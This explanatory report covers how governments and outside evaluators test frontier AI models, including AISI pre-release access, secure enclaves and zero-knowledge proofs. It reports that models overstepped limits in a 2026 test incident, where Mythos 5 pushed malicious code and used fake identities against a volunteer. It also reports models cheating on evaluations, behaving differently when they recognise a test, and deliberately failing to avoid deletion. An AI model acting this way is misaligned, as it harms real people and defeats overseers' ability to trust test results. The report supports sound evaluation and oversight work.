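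The argument that openness favours the stronger side may also be weakening in AI. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. As the gap narrows, Chinese companies have fewer weaknesses to hide but more methods worth protecting, so they would have the same worries about visitors as American companies do now.

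The two countries could avoid most of these problems by first testing an open Chinese model together. Each side's experts could run the same tests on their own computers, then meet to explain any differences in the results. Neither would need access to the other's secrets, and both would learn whether the other's testers were competent and candid. They would learn nothing about the closed and unreleased models that worry each government most, but they would have an agreed method to use if either country later offered to show one.

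## Foreign government institutes that test AI models before release

Britain's AISI has been testing American companies' models before release for almost three years, while the United States and China have only talked about exchanging test methods. AISI tests by invitation because no British law requires companies to submit models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not rule out making such tests compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic released a model without letting AISI test it first.

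### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts, as AISI announced. That August the American institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published their results on 19 November and 18 December, after each model was already available to the public. Testing before release can give a developer time to fix a problem without necessarily giving anyone else an earlier warning.

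On these visits, the British testers worked in partnership with the foreign companies' own government. Cochran's team had measured the Slava's warhead against the American government's wishes, but AISI had that government's support, which probably made the companies more willing to admit foreigners.

### How a hosted test runs

The company and the testers first agree on what the testers will see. METR, a private American evaluator, publishes some of its terms. It tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). METR used an API, which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive its answers, so the weights stayed with Anthropic. METR could also read the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

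METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. As in Wuhan, the host supplied most of the evidence, although METR could at least question the model directly.

Testers usually want access early enough for the company to act on what they find, but the model may then be unfinished. METR, for example, worked with an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the release.

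The company also decides which safeguards to remove. Public models usually come with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. AISI can have these switched off to measure what a model can do, and it leaves safeguards on to test whether someone could get round them. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways past early safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the safeguards.

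Arrangements for publishing test results vary. AISI published its results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its own website, but Anthropic included AISI's results for Claude Opus 5 in its system card. METR drafted its summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR can refuse to approve a misleading summary, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed.

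### What AISI learned about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described how well the model could attack computer systems. In one set of challenges, a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

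Each of those challenges tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

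A later version of Mythos Preview captured the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and passed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). With only ten attempts per version, luck could explain the difference on the company network. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still do at least that much better nearly one time in five. Its success on the industrial simulation, which no model had passed before, is further evidence that it was stronger. Anthropic supplied this later version to its partners, so the first results probably understated the abilities of the model they received.

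The results could overstate or understate the model's abilities. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so an attacker with a larger computing budget might get further. In July AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got its score.

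Even imperfect tests let a government track a trend it could not measure from press releases. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend.

### When a test affects real people

In July 2026, AISI's testers caused a security incident. They were running seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, to compare the networks. They had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, a model took actions outside the test that affected or targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

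In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The setting was unusual, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Some tasks were misconfigured, which led the model to conclude wrongly that it could not solve them within the rules. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

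The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for monitoring the models in real time and received its first alert on 28 July. It stopped the runs within an hour of that alert. Its staff had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. AISI has since restricted internet access and begun adding live monitoring.

The roles of host and visitor were less clear than usual in this incident, because Anthropic supplied the model but AISI set the task and ran the agents in its own research environment. Anthropic could reasonably ask whether AISI had been careful enough, and AISI could ask why the model had deceived people without being told to. Both investigated, and they published their findings on the same day in October.

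Foreign testers were not the only careless ones. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company, during a cyber evaluation that July. Still, a company can cite AISI's incident as a reason to limit what visitors may do with a model.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that AISI had not received the model beforehand, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from it. The British government did not criticise Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that a spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the previous week.

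METR had tested Mythos 5.1, so a lack of time for outside tests does not explain the decision. Anthropic also released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards. AISI could test Fable 5.1 as a customer would, but it had lost the chance to examine the less restricted version and suggest changes before release.

British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration, which had briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models through an export order in June. Anthropic did not explain its decision. It had paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, which might also have contributed. Limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations does not fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let AISI test it.

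Stronger evidence of American pressure appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

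The request is therefore well supported, but its connection to Mythos 5.1 is less certain. The American official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that statement only if American testers had already finished with the model or the government had made an exception. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not confirmed this, saying only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access.

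The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the policy after lobbying by Narayan. American companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, ahead of the model's release on 9 November, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

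Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, had called it "unserious" to build a long-term British AI strategy on AISI's access. The quick reversal suggests he was too pessimistic about the autumn, but his reasoning still holds, since Washington could make the same request again. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law might stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not make the American government let AISI test one. A company under conflicting orders might keep the model out of Britain.

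An institute that depends on being invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. AISI published its incident report on 4 August and missed out on testing Mythos 5.1 four weeks later. Nobody has produced evidence that the report caused the exclusion, but other institutes may notice the order of events. AISI did not noticeably soften its criticism afterwards. On 28 September, before the reported reversal, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

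The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait longer and began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. It did not have access to Mythos 5.1 at that point. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected users, so ENISA could not influence the model before its release, but it could still learn what kind of attacks European organisations should prepare for.

### When a model recognises a test

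By the time AISI received Mythos 5.2, the institute was no longer concerned only with developers' honesty. Even when a company supplies the right model in good faith, the model may behave differently during a test than in use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the findings, models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored. But to behave well only during tests, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use.

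Some models are good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American research organisation IAPS, reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. However, it mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on the model to mention its suspicions would have missed most of those suspicions.

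A model that recognises a test of its abilities can distort the result only by doing worse than it could. IAPS describes a model that worked out every correct answer and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. When testers want to know whether a model will deceive people, a model that recognises the test can make the result too reassuring by behaving well only while it is being tested.

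This problem affects how to interpret an apparent improvement since July. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. The lower rate in simulations fits both explanations.

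A model may also excuse bad behaviour by claiming to recognise a simulation. Researchers at AISI recreated the July test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is not real. The results do not make good behaviour in a simulation any more convincing.

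Testers could make their tests look more like ordinary work, but that is difficult. In April AISI reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had identified the institute by name, despite precautions, and inferred who was operating it. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, argues that testers need white-box access to study cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. A test that uses only questions and answers may be the easiest for a company to host, but it is poorly suited to studying such cases.

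### Exercises by the institutes' network

Government institutes also test models together to compare results. In 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and others launched an international network for this, without China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In July 2025 AISI announced the results of a joint exercise on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore's institute led tests in nine languages of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and AISI led the cybersecurity tests. The institutes also examined whether models could reliably judge what other agents had done, since people cannot read every record of a large test.

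The participants focused more on their methods than on the models' scores. This was sensible because two countries that translate a task differently or give an agent different tools can get different results from the same model and mistake the difference for a disagreement about safety. Agreed methods would also help an institute that cannot get into a company judge whether another institute had run a test properly.

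The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practice. Its meetings do not give every member access to unreleased models, because each company decides which institutes to invite, subject to pressure from its own government. Members that are not invited can help design tests that they cannot run on the newest models.

### Chinese models tested without an invitation

CAISI and AISI could test Kimi K3 without an invitation because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published the model's weights. In July 2026 the two institutes reported that this open-weight model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. CAISI had tested models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, in 2025 and reported that they lagged behind American models in performance and security.

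AISI also estimated how far such models were behind closed models. It found in July that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Testing an open-weight model solves some of the problems of a hosted test but creates others.

| | Hosted test of a closed model | Test of an open-weight model |
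|---|---|---|
| When testing can begin | When the developer allows it, often before release | After the developer publishes the weights |
| Version tested | The developer chooses it and could prepare a special one | The same files that everyone else can download |
| Internal workings | Visible only if the developer agrees | Visible to the testers |
| Publication | Subject to the agreement with the developer | Up to the testers |
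| Correcting a problem | The developer can delay or change the release | Nobody can recall copies already downloaded |

A sceptic would find an open-weight test more convincing because, as the middle rows show, the developer cannot steer it. But the test reveals nothing about models the company has not released, and little about how the company makes decisions. A company that has published its weights may also be willing to discuss its training and safety procedures, but testers will not find out unless they ask for an invitation.

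The results can also be hard to separate from national rivalry. CAISI's parent department restricts China's access to American chips. Chinese readers may reasonably distrust CAISI's choice of tests, but they can download the same model and repeat the tests. With a closed American model, they have to trust AISI's or CAISI's account of its testing.

### Whether allied tests say much about rivals

AISI's work shows that a foreign government can test an unreleased American model, even with safeguards removed, without receiving a copy of its weights. This is useful evidence for designing visits between rivals, but Britain and the United States share intelligence and had agreed to test models together. Even so, the White House wanted its own systems secured before AISI saw the models, and this concern would be much stronger if the visitors worked for China.

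A company would also expect different behaviour from the two sets of visitors. If British testers discovered a serious weakness, they would probably report it to the company. Chinese testers might do the same, or they might keep it for their intelligence services. Years of successful tests by AISI provide almost no evidence about which the Chinese testers would do.

Allied tests could still reassure a rival indirectly if the rival trusted the testers to report bad news. Suppose a Chinese official is 50% sure that an American model has no serious flaw, and thinks AISI would miss or hide half of all serious flaws but never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then raise the official's confidence to 67%. An official who thought AISI would always protect its ally's companies would learn nothing from a clean result.

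AISI criticized Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra even though it needed the cooperation of the American companies that made them, which should make the second view harder to hold. Chinese officials might find a Singaporean team even more credible, because Singapore has close relations with both China and the United States and has already led joint tests. But an American company would probably need Washington's approval to show that team an unreleased model, as it did with the British team.

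## Testing a model without taking its weights

If a Singaporean team tested an unreleased American model, the host would want to protect its weights and the team its test questions, because a company that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them. The answers may also need protection if they contain dangerous information.

Test questions can leak even when nobody means to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models in one investigation. Some companies also game tests. One leading company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the score of the best.

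Protecting one side's secrets tends to expose the other's. Visitors who send their questions over the internet reveal them to the host, but if the host sends its weights to the visitors instead, it cannot stop them from copying the weights.

### What visitors can find and steal

Visitors with black-box access can only put questions to the model. They can discover dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards if they think of the right questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. Visitors would struggle to steal the weights this way, but they could use the model's answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation.

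Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes internally). It may also let visitors fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Patterns in the activations can reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. These internal details would also help someone build a better imitation of the model.

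White-box access covers a model's weights, activations, architecture and training data, along with documents explaining how the company built it. Visitors can trace how the model reaches an answer and look for harmful abilities that it has not shown in tests, but they could also take a copy of the whole model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and that someone then put the full model, including its weights, on a public file-sharing network.

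Tlaie and Farrell also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which visitors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. This would suit a host and visitor who distrust each other, if they could find a place to do it.

### Four places to run a test

| Set-up | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the two sides must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Questions the host can read | Answers | Each other | Very low |
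| Supervised room at the host's site | The visitors and their questions | Notes and results that the host has cleared | Each other, though escorts can watch the visitors | Travel and staff time |
| Third-party facility | Weights and questions | Agreed results | Whoever runs the facility | A secure site and its guards |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights and questions | Agreed results | The chip maker and the cloud provider | Computing up to 5% slower, plus time to agree on the code |

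Visitors usually test the model through a remote interface. The host keeps logs to spot visitors who are collecting answers to build an imitation, but those logs also contain the visitors' questions. Some companies promise to keep no logs, but visitors cannot verify this, nor can they see which model is answering. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the tests on the public version after release to see whether it behaves similarly.

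Visitors can study a model's internals on a screen in a supervised room, with escorts to stop them from taking a copy. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible. Scher and Thiergart think a host could arrange a simpler version within a year, in which inspectors watch the company's own researchers run the tests. The inspectors would need to see enough to be sure the researchers were testing the right model, which might be more than the host wants to show them.

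A third-party facility would be a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart favour it for tests that require fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internals. However, they call mutually trusted computing "a tall order", and the host would have to send its weights off-site. Visitors would still need evidence that the host had brought the right model.

### How an enclave works

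A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor, or sometimes a whole AI chip, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An information barrier in a warhead exercise serves a similar purpose, but an enclave runs on chips that companies can already rent.

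The visitors also need to know what software is running inside. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer and signs the list, producing a report called an attestation. The visitors check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. They also send a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

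A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be public and "reproducible", so that anyone can build it from the source code and get exactly the same file. It must also have no remote login and no way to send out anything except the agreed results.

The host may also want to hide some of its own code, because the code that runs a model can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let the host black out passages, provided software confirms that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The visitors would then know that the hidden code could not leak their questions.

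### One test from start to finish

The following protocol takes its steps from Trask and colleagues and adds Scher and Thiergart's proposal for checking that the tested model is the one in use.

1. The host computes a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, and publishes it. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different result, so the host has committed itself to one model without revealing it.
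2. The two sides agree on a test program, the scores it will release and who will receive them. They can develop it with a mock model and mock questions.
3. One side rents an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. The host sends its weights and the visitors send their questions, both encrypted. As Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains, the host releases the key to its weights only after checking that the enclave is genuine.
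5. The enclave computes the hash of the model it has received and stops if this differs from the published one.
6. Both sides approve the run. The enclave asks the questions, marks the answers, signs the scores together with the model's hash, and deletes everything else.
7. After the model's release, the visitors compare the hash with that of the model the company is actually using.

Releasing only scores protects the weights well. A score out of 1,000 carries at most about ten bits of information, whereas 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contain 1.6 trillion bits. Visitors would need about 160 billion tests to smuggle the weights out through scores. They could extract a short secret, such as the company's hidden instructions to the model, much faster, so the host still has to read the test program before approving it.

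### Where the protocol fails

Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip could defeat the protocol by signing a false attestation that the chip was running the agreed software. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and nobody has tested current AI chips enough in the real world to be confident of their security. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves on ordinary processors, for example by measuring side effects of a computation or deliberately causing faults.

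The company might also use a different model from the one it submitted. The visitors can compare hashes only if the released model runs in an enclave too, or if the company lets someone inspect its servers. Companies run popular models on many machines, so the visitors would have to check a random sample of them.

Developers also often modify a model for legitimate reasons between outside testing and release, and any change alters the hash, whether it fixes a spelling habit or removes a safeguard. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But even a slight difference can be important, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

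Finally, a test run in a secure enclave can still be a poor one. The visitors may not know how best to draw out a dangerous ability, or the developer may have trained the model to underperform. Models that recognise tests add to this problem. An enclave can also make the test worse, because both sides approve the program in advance, so the visitors cannot easily follow up a surprising answer. If half of all models with a dangerous ability would pass the test, running it in an enclave does not make a pass better evidence that a model lacks the ability.

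### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this kind of test in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced AISI's questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

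With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time writing and approving the evaluation. The pilot is useful evidence about procedure but provides little evidence about security, because it involved nothing worth stealing.

Google DeepMind ran a more serious trial with OpenMined's software in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. Testers from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing group, used reserve questions from a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which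 covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see Google's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses, which allowed more careful marking than automatic scoring. But this meant that any dangerous answers would have left the enclave. Google would also have had trouble fixing or disputing a bad result without asking to see the questions behind it.

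The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes the method but not the model's scores, and it discloses the method's gaps. Google's engineers could not use public software to rewrite all the code that runs Gemini, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of that code or restrict it to approved functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild some of the system software to check it, and the testers relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation.

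That last gap matters because enclaves are supposed to protect customers from the cloud provider. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the company most interested in the questions also controlled the machines. The pilot shows that an enclave can prevent questions from accidentally entering training data, but it is much weaker evidence that an enclave could stop a host determined to read them.

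Stanford researchers had to make a similar compromise when they built a private chat system on H100 chips. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that they had to trust Microsoft because its cloud ran closed-source code. Even with open code, they wrote, users would have to trust "Jensen and Lisa", the heads of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD.

Google's trial used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many chips working together, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model's design. Trask and colleagues list clusters of enclaves as their next step. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

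Hospitals may provide more experience with this kind of testing before AI companies do. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code. Hospitals and developers have commercial and privacy reasons to use it, so engineers could find faults in it long before two governments depend on the same technology.

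### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a hosted evaluation, the company would commit to a fixed set of weights, run the model on a question, and produce a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights, without revealing them. The visitors could check the proof on their own computer without trusting the company's chips. However, the company runs the model itself, so it would see the visitors' test questions.

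Proofs for large models used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). The paper repeats an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take 18 days, based on multiplying the 803 seconds by 2,000.

It is probably far too high. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's cost at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token:

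proving time = cost × number of parameters × number of tokens

With 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, this gives about 804 seconds. The reported time therefore seems to cover roughly 2,000 tokens already, so a company that proved a finished answer in one pass would need minutes rather than days.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Some of the gain comes from a better chip, and *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a rival system that hides them, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, counting only the parameters used for each token because some models use only part of their network at a time.

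At FlashProve's rate, a model using 100 billion parameters per token could answer 1,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, and prove every answer in about 16 hours on one chip. That is too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for a hosted evaluation. But the calculation assumes that the rate holds for such a model, and FlashProve worked with only 1,024 tokens of text at a time. An agent attacking a simulated company network may produce far more text than that, and each token takes more computation as the text gets longer.

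Companies can also save time by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method for proving randomly chosen layers of a model, and its largest test was a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If a cheating host altered one of a model's 80 layers and visitors checked eight at random for each answer, they would have a 10% chance of catching the change on any one answer and a 99.5% chance over 50 answers.

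*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then checks one path through the network. The method gives a weaker guarantee, and every check reveals a few of the weights.

Performance still varies enormously. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from the large version of GPT-2 took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors, although that model has fewer than a billion parameters. In June, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) called such systems "early-stage infrastructure". Faster results since then make these systems more promising for scheduled tests, but no AI institute has announced using one on a company's secret frontier model.

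Researchers are separately developing proofs about training, which could eventually help visitors check a company's account of how it made a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token check on models of up to 13 billion parameters. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) noted in May that nobody had yet linked a proof of how a model was trained to a proof of what it later answered.

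### The RUSI access framework

Even with better technology, a company must still decide how much access to grant. Hurel and colleagues proposed a framework for that decision in May 2026, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some of whom worked for frontier laboratories. Google supported the project.

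The framework has three levels of access, which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box. It rates how much each type of access would help an attacker.

| What visitors can do | Steal the model | Recreate its abilities | Get round its safeguards | Alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Medium | Low | High | Not rated |
| Read the internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
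| Change the internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High |
| See the training data | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Changing the internals is the most dangerous overall, because a visitor could plant a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses the model. A host can avoid much of this risk by letting visitors change only a copy of the model and deleting that copy afterwards.

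The framework matches each risk with precautions. It recommends enclaves, screening of the visitors' staff and a duty to destroy data as protection against theft. Login details should expire automatically. Visitors who discover a dangerous ability should have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours.

These are sensible precautions, and a host could adopt most of them without new technology. But the framework covers how visitors might harm a developer much more fully than how a developer might misuse their questions or show them the wrong model. Google's support makes that imbalance worth noting, although the authors set out to study the security risks of granting access. They call their ratings indicative and want to revise them as real evaluations produce more evidence.

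The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so a company hosting a foreign state's institute would have to adapt it. A private evaluator that leaked a model could face a lawsuit, but a foreign government might want the model for itself and be hard to sue.

### Allies now, rivals later

Allies can already test each other's models through a remote interface under a contract, as AISI has done with American models. Enclaves could improve these tests by keeping AISI's questions out of training data. Google's pilot may be secure enough for this, since a company that wants AISI's good opinion has little reason to attack its own chips to steal the questions.

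Scher and Thiergart write that outside evaluations rely almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting adversarially. A hostile state could spend heavily on breaking an enclave and would have plenty of time alone with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect that secure tests between rivals could take several years to achieve if current chips have flaws that nobody can repair.

An enclave's guarantee holds only if the chip maker and the cloud provider do not work together against the user. If a Chinese institute tested an American model on an American chip in an American cloud, the US government could pressure every company involved. American visitors would have the same worry about a Chinese model on a Chinese chip. Moving the test to a neutral country would make it harder to tamper with the machine on site, but it would not remove a flaw the manufacturer had built in.

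In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider what rivals would need to check compliance with a treaty, and much of it would also help with a voluntary test. They want security features with public designs that both sides can examine, and small groups of computers that both sides can guard. Devices that both sides have vetted could also record the data passing between chips, which might let them use existing chips without trusting them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round these technical checks until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

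They think whistleblowers and staff interviews could help sooner, because these need no new technology. But the host of a voluntary visit can withdraw its invitation, which lets it control which employees the visitors meet.

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually suit rivals better than enclaves would, because the visitors would not have to trust anyone's chip. The host would see the visitors' questions, so they could write a new set for each visit and assume that the host will keep the old one. That would be hard for subjects such as biological weapons, where few people can write good questions and the questions themselves may be sensitive. It would be fairly easy for tests of ordinary refusals, and the two governments could publish the used questions afterwards so that others could repeat the test on models they already have access to.

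## Outside experts inside an AI company

A secure test can show visitors what one model can do, but not how the company that built it makes decisions. The engineers in the earlier example might confirm that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. They still would not know whether the company's safety staff had the power to stop the release of a model that could. They would also know little about models that only the company's staff use. A January 2025 entry in METR's *Updates* argues that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage AI's risks, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

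### What a company could show

Visitors have to spend time inside the company to answer such questions. Managed access, with escorts and set routes, would suit most of the items below.

| What the host shows | What it would prove | What a rival could learn | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt drill | Staff can stop a running job within a measured time | How long a shutdown takes and which systems depend on each other | Visitors choose the moment, and one job from a list the host can afford to interrupt |
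| Incident records | Staff notice problems and follow them up | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | Visitors pick closed cases from a numbered list, and the host removes names |
| Safety reviews | Safety staff have delayed or changed a release | Capabilities and release plans | Visitors read reviews of models already on sale |
| Staff interviews | Staff know the rules and feel able to object | Research methods, and which employees might be worth recruiting | Visitors choose whom to meet, and managers stay out of the room |
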